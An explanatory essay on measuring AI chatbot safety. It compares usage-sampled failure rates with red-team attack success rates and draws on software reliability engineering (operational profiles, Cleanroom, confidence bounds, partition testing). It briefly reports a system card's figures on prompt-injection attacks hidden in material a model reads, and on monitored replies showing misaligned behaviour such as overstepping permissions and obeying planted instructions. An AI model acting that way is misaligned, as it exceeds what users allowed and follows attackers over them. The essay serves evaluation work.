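# Testing AI safety on real usage and by adversarial search

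## Two ways to choose safety tests, and what each one counts

To test an AI system for safety, testers give it an input and record whether the output does something the developer has ruled out. With a chatbot, the input is a conversation and the output is a reply. A bad reply might explain how to make a poison gas, or describe a web search that never took place. There are far more possible conversations than any computer could run, so testers have to choose which ones to try, and there are two broad ways to do it.

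Testers can sample from use by drawing requests at random from what people really type into the chatbot, running the model on them and counting the failures. This estimates how often users encounter failures. Testers can also carry out an adversarial search, which is any procedure, by people or by software, that looks for inputs likely to cause a failure. This finds particular failures and gives some idea of how hard they are to provoke. OpenAI's research post *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) makes a similar distinction between stress-testing a model in rare situations and working out which misbehaviour will occur in use, and how often.

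The two methods differ in how they pick cases, which has little to do with whether the cases are real. OpenAI keeps a set of test prompts called Challenging Prompts, all taken from real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) classes these prompts as adversarially selected because they were chosen for making earlier models misbehave. A random sample of traffic will also contain some attacks, since some users try to make models misbehave.

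Adversarial search in AI is usually called red teaming. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". This definition doesn't require testers to measure a failure rate. Much red teaming serves as what *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls an "existence proof", in which the team shows that a bad behaviour is possible by producing one example of it.

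### Inputs, failures and graders

This section uses the example of a public chatbot with written rules about what it must refuse. An input, written x, is the whole conversation up to and including the user's latest message, as Williams and colleagues also define it. It includes the earlier turns because a sentence that is harmless as an opening message can be alarming after ten messages about a neighbour.

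Some inputs turn up far more often than others. Let P(x) be the probability that a request drawn at random from the chatbot's traffic is x. In software engineering, the inputs a system meets in use and their relative frequencies are called its operational profile. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, define the term this way and tell testers to select cases in proportion to those frequencies. Nobody could write out a chatbot's full profile, but testers don't need to if they have logs, because drawing uniformly at random from the logs gives each kind of conversation its proper weight.

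Musa and Ackerman define a failure as a run whose outputs do not conform to the requirements. The chatbot's requirements are its developer's rules on content and conduct, so any failure rate depends on the rules used. If the developer tightens the rules on medical advice, the measured rate can rise even if the model has not changed.

Tests also need a grader to decide whether a given reply broke the rules. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes between code, language models, and humans as graders. Code is cheap to run and gives the same verdict every time, but it can reject valid answers that come in an unexpected form. A language model can handle free text, but testers need to calibrate it against human graders. Human experts set the standard, but they are slow and too expensive to grade a million replies.

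A language model's replies involve chance, so it may refuse a prompt once and comply with the same prompt the next time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability, written q(x) here, as the chance that a single reply to it shows the behaviour in question. A tester estimates q(x) by running the prompt many times. For example, 3 failures in 200 runs suggest a q(x) of about 1.5%. A single run gives only a pass or a fail, and a prompt with a q(x) of 1% will pass that run 99 times in 100.

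### Three quantities that all get called "the failure rate"

With P and q in hand, the usage-weighted failure rate is

F = Σ P(x) q(x),

the sum running over all inputs. Each input contributes its chance of failing multiplied by how often it occurs. F is the share of real requests that end in failure, and a random sample from use estimates it directly: the number of failures divided by the number of requests.

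The attack success rate is the share of attempts in an adversarial test that a grader judges to have caused the failure sought. If testers try attacks a₁ to aₙ once each, its expected value is

A = (1/n) Σ q(aᵢ),

the plain average of q over the attacks tried. P does not appear. An attack that ten thousand users send every day and an attack that exists only in the tester's notebook count the same.

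Testers often give each attack several tries and count it as a success if any try works, so the result is not a single-try success rate. A prompt with elicitation probability q succeeds at least once in k independent tries with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. With q = 0.2 and ten tries, that is 89%. For agents, Anthropic gives both the chance of at least one success in k trials and the chance that all k succeed. An attacker needs only one success, so the defender needs all ten replies in this example to be safe, which happens 11% of the time. Below, "attack success rate" means one try per attack unless a number of tries is given. Researchers disagree about how comparable published rates are.

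The worst case is

W = max q(x), over all allowed inputs x,

the highest elicitation probability that any permitted input reaches. "Allowed" carries a lot of weight in that definition. Somebody has to say how long the conversation may be, and whether the attacker can alter the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) or only type messages like any other user. Even with the boundary fixed, nobody can compute W for a real chatbot. A search that finds a prompt working 60% of the time has shown that W is at least 0.6, and a better search may push that figure up. Jones and colleagues work with a more tractable relative, the worst-query risk, which is the largest q among n prompts drawn from some stated distribution. It tends to grow as n grows, for the simple reason that more draws give more chances of hitting a bad prompt.

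### One chatbot, three numbers

Suppose requests to the chatbot fall into three strata, or groups that testers can sample and count separately. Ordinary requests are about recipes, homework and emails. Sensitive requests touch on drugs, self-harm or weapons but involve no attempt to trick the chatbot. Attacks are attempts to get around its rules. The figures in this example are invented.

| Stratum | Requests per million | Chance of failure per request | Expected failures per million |
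|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 990,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9.9 |
| Sensitive | 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 | 9.9 |
| Attacks | 100 | 1 in 5 | 20 |
| All requests | 1,000,000 | about 1 in 25,000 | 39.8 |

The usage-weighted failure rate is about 40 per million, or 0.004%. The attack success rate, for testers who try attacks like the ones in the traffic, is 20%, about five thousand times higher. That 20% is an average, and success rates can vary widely between attacks. Perhaps most of the attacks almost never work, while one prompt with an odd framing that a user found works 90% of the time. If no allowed input succeeds more often than that prompt, the worst-case failure rate is 90%.

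All three numbers are true of the same model on the same day. Someone who reports that the chatbot "fails 20% of the time" and someone who reports that it fails once in 25,000 requests are both right, because they have averaged over different things.

Now let a tester draw 10,000 requests at random. The sample will contain about 9,900 ordinary requests, 99 sensitive ones and a single attack, and in more than a third of such samples there will be no attack at all. The expected number of failures is 0.4. The chance of seeing none is (1 − 0.0000398)^10,000, which is 0.67. About two times in three, then, the test comes back perfectly clean, on a chatbot that produces 40 failures in every million requests. The tester would need around 75,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. (A clean test still supports an upper bound on the failure rate, which reliability engineers know how to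 calculate.)

Jones and colleagues call the chance of at least one failure in n requests the aggregate risk. For the invented chatbot, this risk is one in three at 10,000 requests, and at a million a failure is almost certain. Because the risk grows with the number of requests, they distrust small tests even when the prompts perfectly resemble real use. Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models answer billions of queries a day.

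A red team, by contrast, should find about 20 failures by trying 100 attacks once each. But it can't calculate the overall rate of 40 failures per million requests from that result alone. It would also need to know that attacks make up one request in ten thousand, and how often the model fails in the ordinary and sensitive strata, which together supply half of all failures. Sampling real usage can miss rare prompts that often cause failures. If the prompt that fails 90% of the time turns up once in ten million requests, it adds less than one failure per ten million to the usage-weighted rate, and no sample of practical size will contain it. OpenAI replays past conversations through a new model, and puts the lowest rate this method can detect at about one occurrence in 200,000 messages.

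Grading errors also affect the two procedures differently. Even a grader that catches every real failure and wrongly flags only one harmless reply in 10,000 would raise about 100 false alarms over a million ordinary requests. With 40 real failures among those requests, the measured rate would be three and a half times the true one. In a test of 1,000 attacks, the same grader would see about 800 harmless replies and most likely flag none of them. When failures are this rare in ordinary use, the accuracy of a usage-weighted rate depends on rechecking the flagged replies.

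### What moves each number

P depends on the users, and q depends on the model and any filters the developer has put around it. The three quantities can therefore change separately, which in practice leads people to misread them.

Suppose the user with the 90% prompt posts it on a forum, and its use grows from almost nothing to 1,000 requests per million. That adds 900 failures per million and raises the usage-weighted rate from 40 to roughly 940, although neither the model nor the worst case has changed. A worst case that seems unimportant in practice today is a fair guide to what the usage-weighted rate could become once people share the prompt.

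Suppose instead that the developer blocks that prompt while it is still one of the 100 attacks per million. The worst case falls from 90% to the success rate of the next-best prompt, which is a gain in security. The attack success rate falls only from 20% to about 19%, and the usage-weighted rate falls by one failure per million, which is too small to show up on a product dashboard.

The attack success rate depends on who picked the attacks. If 100 prompts work 20% of the time, adding 900 that never work lowers the rate to 2%. A weak red team can therefore make a model look strong without intending to. The rate is much more useful for comparing a model before and after a change, because both measurements can use the same attacks, provided the model wasn't trained on them.

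### Who needs which number

A product team deciding whether to ship a new model can use the usage-weighted failure rate to estimate how many users will run into trouble next month, and whether that is more or fewer than with the current model. This rate counts a rude remark and a working recipe for nerve gas as one failure each, so the team will want it broken down by severity, as Musa and Ackerman recommended for software.

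The security team assumes someone is attacking the system. It wants to know how often known kinds of attack succeed, how many tries an attacker needs, and whether a recent fix helped. It can answer these questions with attack success rates, as long as it states the number of tries for each rate.

A regulator may need any of the three quantities. For harms that add up over many conversations, such as poor medical advice, the natural choice is the usage-weighted rate. For help with a biological weapon, where a single success could be one too many, the worst case matters more, and the regulator has to accept a lower limit on it instead of a measurement. Either way, the rule must specify the quantity. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns regulators that treating "red-teaming" as a synonym for AI testing leaves a requirement wide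 open to interpretation. A developer could satisfy a rule that only requires red teaming without estimating how often its users encounter a failure.

Developers sometimes publish figures of all these kinds together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model the company released in September 2026, includes a rate from replayed real work. On 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, an automated monitor flagged 34 replies, or 0.063%, for serious misaligned behaviour. The card also reports an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the model reads. For attackers who adapt over several turns, it plots a curve that is close to a worst-case measure, because the model succeeds at n attempts only if it avoids unsafe help in all n. OpenAI warns that error rates on its deliberately hard test prompts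 "are not representative of average production traffic". The 0.063% rate doesn't represent the public's use either, because it comes from engineers inside one company, on tasks whose files OpenAI could reconstruct. The figures also measure different kinds of misbehaviour, from overstepping permissions to obeying a planted instruction, so reweighting could not convert one into another.

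## Reliability testing on an operational profile in software engineering

A telephone switch handles millions of calls, most of them of a few common kinds, and its owner wants to know how many will fail. Long before chatbots existed, reliability engineers worked out how to draw tests from expected use and how much they could conclude if every test passed. The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot, with the same limits.

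### Building a profile by hand

A chatbot's developer can sample from logs, but a telephone switch that hasn't been installed yet has none, so its developer has to estimate the operational profile. John Musa's *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (1993), written at AT&T Bell Labs, set out a five-step method for doing this.

The tester first lists the kinds of customer who will buy the system, such as offices and hotels, and estimates each kind's share of total use. Next she divides each customer's share among kinds of user, which in a hotel means guests, receptionists and the technician. *How is an Operational Profile Developed?* (1999), a slide on the method, also counts the system itself and outside systems, such as the telephone network, as sources of operations. The third step covers system modes, such as normal traffic, overload and maintenance, because people use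 the system differently in each. Fourth, the tester lists the functions each user needs in each mode, in the user's terms. Finally, she translates these functions into operations, the tasks as the finished program carries them out. A function may need several operations or share one with other functions.

The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. In an invented example, hotels account for 40% of a switch's use, receptionists for 10% of hotel use, normal traffic for 90% of receptionists' use, and wake-up calls for 25% of that normal traffic. The path's probability is 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.25, or 0.9%. If guests can set wake-up calls through the same operation, the tester adds the probability of their path to the operation's total.

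Musa (1999), in *How Testers Can Use a Software Reliability Engineering (SRE) Maturity Model*, gives a complete profile for "Fone Follower", a lightly disguised AT&T service. Subscribers enter the numbers where they expect to be, and the service forwards their calls, then tries their pager, then voice mail. The last column below, added here, shows the average number of tests each operation would receive if testers drew 500 tests strictly by the profile.

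| Operation | Probability | Tests out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Voice call, no pager, answered | 0.18 | 90 |
| Voice call, no pager, not answered | 0.17 | 85 |
| Voice call, pager, answered | 0.17 | 85 |
| Fax call | 0.15 | 75 |
| Voice call, pager, answered on page | 0.12 | 60 |
| Voice call, pager, not answered on page | 0.10 | 50 |
| Phone number entry | 0.10 | 50 |
| Audit of part of the number database | 0.009 | 4.5 |
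| Add subscriber | 0.0005 | 0.25 |
| Delete subscriber | 0.0005 | 0.25 |
| Recover from hardware failure | 0.000001 | 0.0005 |

Five hundred such tests would almost never include a recovery from hardware failure, which is rare but critical for a telephone company. Musa therefore gives critical operations more tests than their share of use. The raw proportion of failing tests then no longer estimates the failure rate in use, so testers have to weight each operation's results by the operation's probability in real use.

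Sampling within an operation is cruder. Musa's walk-through in StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* gives fax calls a slightly larger share, 17%, or 85 of 500 test cases. Testers then choose among classes of input, such as fax numbers in the local calling area, with equal probability. If there were two classes and 90% of faxes went to local numbers, half the fax tests would still use non-local numbers. A random draw from logs would roughly preserve the real proportions.

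During the main system test, the software runs operations at random times, with probabilities taken from the operational profile, and testers record when each failure occurs. For Fone Follower, the target was four failures per million calls. The first three failures came after 187,500, 312,500 and 1.25 million calls. On Musa's chart, the first two were inconclusive and the third put the product in the "accept" region, because three failures in 1.25 million calls is a rate of 2.4 per million. A product can therefore pass the test despite failures, as long as they are far enough apart.

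Musa credits the approach with a tenfold drop in customer-reported problems on AT&T's Definity switch, and with cutting system-test time by half and development time by 30%. But *A software reliability engineering success story* (Jensen, 1995) describes several quality initiatives on Definity over five years, including incremental development as well as testing on an operational profile, so the gains can't all be due to how testers chose their cases.

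### Cleanroom and tests as journeys

A second tradition developed at IBM, and Mills, Dyer and Linger described it in *Cleanroom Software Engineering* in 1987. Cleanroom programmers check their code by mathematical argument, and in the strict version of the method they don't run it at all. A separate team runs it for the first time, on cases drawn at random from expected use, and certifies the reliability it observes. Linger's *Cleanroom Software Engineering for Zero-Defect Software* describes the product as "zero defects with high probability". Statistical testing alone could not establish this, because it can miss rare defects.

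Cleanroom testers came to describe use as a Markov chain, a diagram of states in which the chance of each next step depends only on the current state. For example, a caller who lifts the handset might dial with probability 0.9 or hang up with probability 0.1. After dialling, the caller gets an answer with probability 0.6, a busy tone with 0.2 and no answer with 0.2. A program generates a test by starting at the first state and choosing each step at random, according to these probabilities, until the call ends. The sequence "lift, dial, busy" has probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

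*Satellite Control System Testing and Certification* describes the whole process for one system. The team sets its goals, draws the states and the allowed moves between them, assigns probabilities to those moves, checks the model against known or expected use, and then generates tests. The chain records the order of events, which a plain list of operations does not. Building such a model takes work, and the National Research Council's *Application of Statistical Science to Testing and Evaluating Software Intensive Systems* (1999) acknowledged that these techniques were not in widespread use.

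### What a clean test proves

Suppose a tester draws n cases from the profile and sees no failures. If each case fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p makes a clean run unlikely, so the clean run is evidence against it. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

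The approximation, which engineers and doctors call the rule of three, works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and −ln(0.05) is 2.996. A thousand trials without a failure support a claim of fewer than 3 failures per thousand, and 30,000 support a claim of fewer than 1 in 10,000.

For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes −ln(0.01), or 4.6. To claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 at that level, the tester needs n = ln(0.01)/ln(0.9999), or about 46,000 trials, with no failures. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 66,000 trials in total to make the same claim.

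The previous section's invented chatbot fails 40 times per million requests, yet it had a two-in-three chance of passing 10,000 random requests without a failure. After such a pass, the tester can claim at 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 300 per million. The actual rate is below that bound, which is loose because 10,000 requests are too few to support a tighter one.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a test of this length would find at least one failure at least 95% of the time. It does not by itself mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound, because that probability also depends on how likely the various rates were thought to be before the test.

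### An even chance of as long again

Testers count hours instead of trials when a program runs continuously. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone with no prior knowledge should expect after seeing such a program run for t hours without failure.

Let λ be the unknown failure rate per hour. At a constant rate λ, the chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt). Littlewood and Strigini represent ignorance by treating every value of λ as equally plausible at the start. By Bayes' theorem, the plausibility of each λ after the clean test is then proportional to e^(−λt), and scaling the total to 1 gives the density t·e^(−λt). The chance of surviving a further s hours is the average of e^(−λs) over that density:

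∫ t·e^(−λt) · e^(−λs) dλ = t/(t + s), with λ running from zero to infinity.

When s equals t, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To be 95% sure that it will, the observer would need to have seen 19,000 hours without failure.

This is consistent with the rule of three, though it sounds much more pessimistic. The same density gives a 95% probability that λ is below 3/t. At a rate of 3/t, the next t hours would bring three failures on average, so even a system that meets the bound may fail soon.

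The obvious objection is that nobody starts out that ignorant, and Littlewood and Strigini accept that their starting point is "rather unrealistic". They therefore work out what an engineer would have to believe beforehand in order to conclude, after 1,000 clean hours, that a system has an even chance of lasting a million. In one of their examples, the engineer must begin by giving it a 46% chance. The test raises this to 50%. Almost all the confidence was there before the test started, and it would need support from somewhere else. (Later work on conservative Bayesian arguments tries to get by with weaker starting beliefs.)

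### One failure in a billion hours

Civil airliners are usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. The number of aircraft in service makes such a strict requirement reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that a system that just meets it still has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

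Showing by testing, with 95% confidence, that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, argues against trying. It considers a stricter requirement, a probability of failure of no more than one in a billion on a ten-hour flight, which means an average time to failure of ten billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli add that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies to be tested.

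Engineers have tried several ways around this. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement, which is called reliability growth modelling. It gives good predictions at modest levels of reliability, but further testing improves reliability less and less because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In the test data Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, reaching the 130th failure took nearly twelve times as much total running time as reaching the 40th, while the average time to failure improved less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of execution.

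Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experimental program in which removing bugs had cut the failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. They calculated that, if the trend continued perfectly, the program would need 23 bugs removed to meet the flight requirement, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version failed once in a million runs and failures were independent, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But separately written programs don't fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini give a reason: some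 inputs are harder to handle correctly, so an input that makes one team's program fail is more likely to make another's fail. Testers could measure how often versions fail together, but showing that this is rare enough would again take thousands of years of testing.

A development method's good record gives only limited confidence in the next product built with it. Assuming no prior knowledge of the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next product will succeed at (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes in n projects. Five successful projects give 6/7, or 86%, far below the confidence an airliner needs.

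The two papers don't rule out extremely reliable software. Bell's telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. People knew this from watching many copies operate for a long time. The papers claim only that tests of feasible length couldn't have shown such reliability beforehand.

Both pairs of researchers wanted to narrow the gap between the reliability required and the reliability that testing could show. Butler and Finelli saw a choice between requiring less reliability and giving up on measuring it experimentally, and they liked neither. Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing the wider system so that no single program has to be so reliable. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Showing that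 rate at 99% confidence takes the 46,000-trial test, which a laboratory can run. Separate safety mechanisms have to provide the rest of the required reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the 2010 edition of the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

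High reliability is easier to test for in a chatbot than in a flight computer. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a day, and that testers can run in a tenth of a second per input, could meet the billion-to-one standard in 1.3 years of testing. The barrier is the number of real-world inputs that each test has to represent. Developers who count chatbot failures per request can run thousands of copies at once, so they can feasibly test 3 million requests, which is enough to claim fewer than one failure per million if none of them fails. Someone still has to judge the replies, however, and Butler and Finelli warned that deciding whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it.

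### When the assumptions fail

All these bounds assume that trials are independent, the profile is correct, the tester notices every failure, and the system doesn't change. Real tests often violate more than one of these assumptions.

Trials are not independent when a shared cause can make them fail together. If 46,000 test cases are 4,600 situations, each worded in ten trivially different ways, and all ten wordings always pass or fail together, the tester has only 4,600 independent trials. The 99% bound is then 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. Restarting the program before each case makes the trials more independent, but the test can then never reveal a fault that takes three days of continuous running to build up.

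If the checker misses some failures, the bound on the failure rate must be divided by the fraction it detects. For example, if it detects only half of all failures, a clean run of n trials limits the rate of detected failures to 3/n, and the true rate could be as high as 6/n. If the checker never recognises some kind of failure, a clean run of any length puts no bound on that kind's rate, and the remedy is a better checker rather than more trials.

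When a programmer fixes a fault found in testing, Littlewood and Strigini argue against counting the earlier failure-free hours towards the repaired program, because a fix can introduce a new fault and there is no limit to how much damage a bad one can do. They think the only way to become confident in a fix is to run the new version for a long time without failure. They report that the reliability of some large systems eventually levels off because a further fix is as likely to make matters worse as better. Retraining a language model can alter its behaviour on every kind of input at once, so clean results from the old version are even weaker evidence about the new one.

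### How much a wrong profile matters

In the StickyMinds article, Musa argues that even with mistakes in the estimated probabilities, the advantage of having a profile "far outweighs not having one at all". This is a good argument for using a profile to divide up testing effort, but a weaker one for trusting the failure rate measured with it.

The estimated and true probabilities each add up to 1, so overestimates and underestimates in the profile balance. If all operations are equally likely to fail, these errors leave the usage-weighted failure rate unchanged, and if the failure chances are close, they change it only slightly. Suppose Fone Follower's fax calls fail 20 times per million and its voice calls 10 times. Overestimating the share of fax calls by five percentage points, and underestimating the share of voice calls by the same amount, raises the estimated overall rate by only half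 a failure per million.

Suppose that adding a subscriber fails once in 1,000 attempts. At the listed probability of 0.0005, this contributes half a failure per million operations. If a sales campaign raises the true probability to 0.01, it contributes ten. With a target of four per million, the service could pass its test and then miss the target by a wide margin. This happens when testers underestimate the use of an operation that fails often. They can most easily misjudge both use and failure rate for rarely used operations, because they have few records of their use and run few tests on them.

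There is little field evidence on this, but some comes from Bell Labs. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) describes a large industrial system that testers had run according to its operational profile. When outside users tried it in a beta test, its reliability differed from the reliability model's prediction. The analysts attributed the gap to differences between the assumed profile and actual use, and the team changed its system testing as a result. However, they arrived at this explanation after seeing the gap, which an error in the model could also have produced.

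A profile that is correct on average may still be wrong for a particular customer. Littlewood and Strigini call it a truism that the same operating system is much more reliable at some sites than at others. They also say that nobody could use growth models to predict reliability in one environment from results in another. Testers who have kept a separate failure rate for each operation can do part of this by multiplying those rates by the new site's probabilities. This works only if the new users do the same things within each operation as the old ones did, and use only operations that were in the original profile.

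The best remedy is to measure use directly. Musa's five-level scale grades how well a project applies his methods. Teams at levels two to four work from an estimated profile, and only teams at level five measure the profile in the field and use it in the next release.

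## Software studies comparing operational tests with fault-seeking tests

Testers draw operational tests from the operational profile to estimate how reliable a program is. Most programmers, though, test to find faults and fix them. Waiting for failures to turn up in ordinary use seems a waste of time to them, so they prefer to try inputs they expect to cause trouble, such as an empty file or the largest number a field accepts. This is adversarial search applied to conventional software. Since the 1980s, researchers have argued about which kind of test leaves users with the better program.

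Neither side had much evidence, but the argument mattered in practice because strict Cleanroom teams gave up fault-seeking tests. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) report in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* that this alarmed experienced developers, such as those working on flight-control software, and that one critic accused Cleanroom of creating false confidence.

### Random tests against partition tests

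The early studies compared random testing with partition testing. A partition tester divides the possible inputs into groups that the program should handle alike, and tries at least one input from each. For a program that classifies triangles, the groups might be equilateral, isosceles and scalene triangles. A random tester ignores the groups and draws from all possible inputs.

Duran and Ntafos published the first precise comparison in 1984, using simulated programs. Hamlet and Taylor (1990) describe the set-up in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*. Each simulated program had 25 or 50 strata, and the partition tester ran one test in each. A stratum had a 2% chance of failing on more than 98% of its inputs, and otherwise it failed on fewer than 4.9%. The random tester ran the same number of tests, distributed according to each stratum's randomly chosen share of use. The two methods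 did about equally well at finding at least one failure, although the set-up should have favoured partition testing because most strata were nearly all good or nearly all bad. It took 32 random tests to match 25 partition tests, so random testing is cheaper for the same result if working out the strata makes each test more than 28% more expensive.

Hamlet and Taylor found this so counterintuitive that they varied the number of strata, the failure rates and the tests per stratum. Partition testing was always more likely to find a failure, but random testing's chance was always at least 80% as high. They also noticed that the simulated programs failed on about 4% of inputs, which is far too often for released software.

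They then calculated the largest possible advantage when every stratum is equally common in use. If one of 1,000 strata fails on every input and the others never fail, one test per stratum is certain to find the failure. A thousand random tests miss the bad stratum 37% of the time, so they are 63% as effective, which is the lowest figure possible in this model.

Partition testing's advantage grew when Hamlet and Taylor made the failing strata rare in use. In one experiment, they simulated 24 "hidden" strata and adjusted one exposed stratum to keep the overall failure rate constant. Partition testing was clearly better at low overall failure rates when each hidden stratum had at least a 1% chance of failing on every input, but random testing was significantly better when that chance was 0.1%. They concluded that dividing up the inputs helps only if it directs more tests to where failures are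 likely.

They therefore proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates on routines that someone has reason to distrust, such as those written by the project's least experienced programmer, those with a history of failure, and those a designer feels uneasy about. Such tests are good for finding faults, but once the programmers have fixed those faults, passing the same tests again gives little evidence about the rest of the program. Even if 100 tests, one in each of 100 strata, all pass, they support only the claim that the program fails less than about once in 25 uses.

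In *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, Weyuker and Jeng (1991) studied when partition testing does better or worse than random testing. In their model, a random test is equally likely to use any input. If all strata are the same size and get the same number of tests, partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure, wherever the failing inputs are. With k strata and one test in each, the probability that partition testing misses every failure is the product of the strata's pass rates. For random testing, the probability is the average pass rate raised to the power k, which is never smaller than that product.

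The guarantee doesn't hold when the strata differ in size. Suppose one stratum holds 99% of the inputs, and the software fails on 1% of those but never on inputs from the other stratum. A tester who runs 50 tests in each stratum has about a 40% chance of finding a failure, against 63% for 100 random tests, because half of her tests go to the stratum with no failures.

Other statisticians thought the critics had overstated their case. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) argues that some of the published conclusions about partition testing's inefficiency were wrong. Partition testing does far better in some simple cases. Suppose a program has 20 strata, one of which accounts for nearly all use, and each stratum has an independent 1% chance of failing on all its inputs. Twenty tests drawn at random from use would nearly all land in the heavily used stratum and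 find a failure only about 1% of the time, while one test per stratum would find a failure 18% of the time.

Most of the extra failures in that example, though, are in strata that hardly anyone uses. Ntafos (2001) notes in *On comparisons of random, partition, and proportional partition testing* that the early studies scored a method by its chance of finding at least one failure. Under that score, finding a fault that causes a failure every day counts the same as finding one that causes a failure once a century.

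### Scoring a method by the program it leaves behind

Frankl and colleagues proposed a different score, called delivered reliability. Testers run their tests, programmers fix whatever fails, and the method's score depends on how often the repaired program fails in use.

They were wary of the word "fault" because two programmers may fix the same failure with different changes. They worked instead with failure regions, which are sets of failing inputs that a particular change fixes. Below, "fault" means a failure region.

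Let rᵢ be the chance that a random use of the program runs into fault i, and dᵢ the chance that a single test does. All of T independent tests miss the fault with probability (1 − dᵢ)ᵀ, and in that case it goes on causing failures at rate rᵢ. The expected failure rate after testing and fixing is therefore

R(T) = Σ rᵢ (1 − dᵢ)ᵀ,

summed over all faults. For operational tests, dᵢ equals rᵢ, because the tests come from the same distribution as the uses. Fault-seekers try to make dᵢ larger.

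If there is only one fault and both kinds of test cost the same, crafted tests succeed whenever d is greater than r. If one crafted test costs as much as 20 operational ones, it must be more than 20 times as likely to hit the fault (for small probabilities). *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* examines the same trade-off for an ideal systematic tester who hits a new stratum with every test. Even this tester becomes less efficient as the analysis behind each test gets more expensive.

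When a program has several faults, the testing method that finds more failures may not deliver the better program. Frankl and colleagues describe a "debugger's nightmare", a program with many faults that are easy to find but rarely affect users, and one fault that is hard to find but affects them often. A tester who seeks faults keeps finding and fixing the easy ones, and users notice almost no improvement.

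Which method does better also depends on the number of tests. In one of their examples, a program has one fault that affects 1 in 1,000 uses and 19 that each affect 1 in 10,000, so it starts with 2,900 failures per million uses. The fault-seeker divides her tests equally among 20 strata, one for each fault. Each test in the big fault's stratum has a 5% chance of finding it, but she has almost no chance of finding the others. After 400 tests, she leaves an average of 2,260 failures per million, against 2,500 for operational testing. The two methods are equal at about 1,318 tests. After 10,000, operational testing has cut the rate to 700 per million, while the fault-seeker's rate is still 1,900 because she hasn't found any of the small faults.

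A testing method can also leave a lower average failure rate but be less likely to meet a target. Frankl and colleagues consider a program with one fault that affects 1% of uses and five that each affect 0.1%. To reach the target total failure rate of 1%, the programmers must fix either the big fault or all five small ones. Each tester gets six tests. The fault-seeker runs one test in each fault's stratum, with a 50% chance of hitting each small fault and a 1% chance of hitting the big one. She finds at least one fault 97% of the time, against 9% for the operational tester, and leaves a slightly lower average failure rate. But she reaches the target only 4% of the time, against 6%, because only one of her tests can find the big fault, while any of the operational tester's six can.

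Programs also differ in ways testers can't see in advance. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs* (Strigini and Pizza, 1998) extended the modelling to programs of varying quality. Frankl and colleagues cite preliminary results from the same two researchers suggesting that even if a fault-seeking tester did better on average, their results would vary more, so they would more often deliver a program with an unacceptably high failure rate.

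These mathematical results use invented failure rates, so they show that either method can do better, but not how often each does on real programs. The model also assumes that testers notice every failure, that each fix removes the whole fault and adds no new one, and that everyone who hits a given fault makes the same fix. Frankl and colleagues especially doubted the last assumption. A tester who was seeking faults in one stratum when the program failed may repair only the part of the fault that lies there.

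### Two faults, and what changes when one costs more

A smaller invented example shows how much the comparison depends on the score. A program has two faults. The common fault affects 1 in 1,000 uses but is hard to find deliberately, so a fault-seeking test hits it once in 100,000 tries. The rare fault affects 1 in 10 million uses, but fault-seeking testers look for faults of this kind and hit it once in 50 tries.

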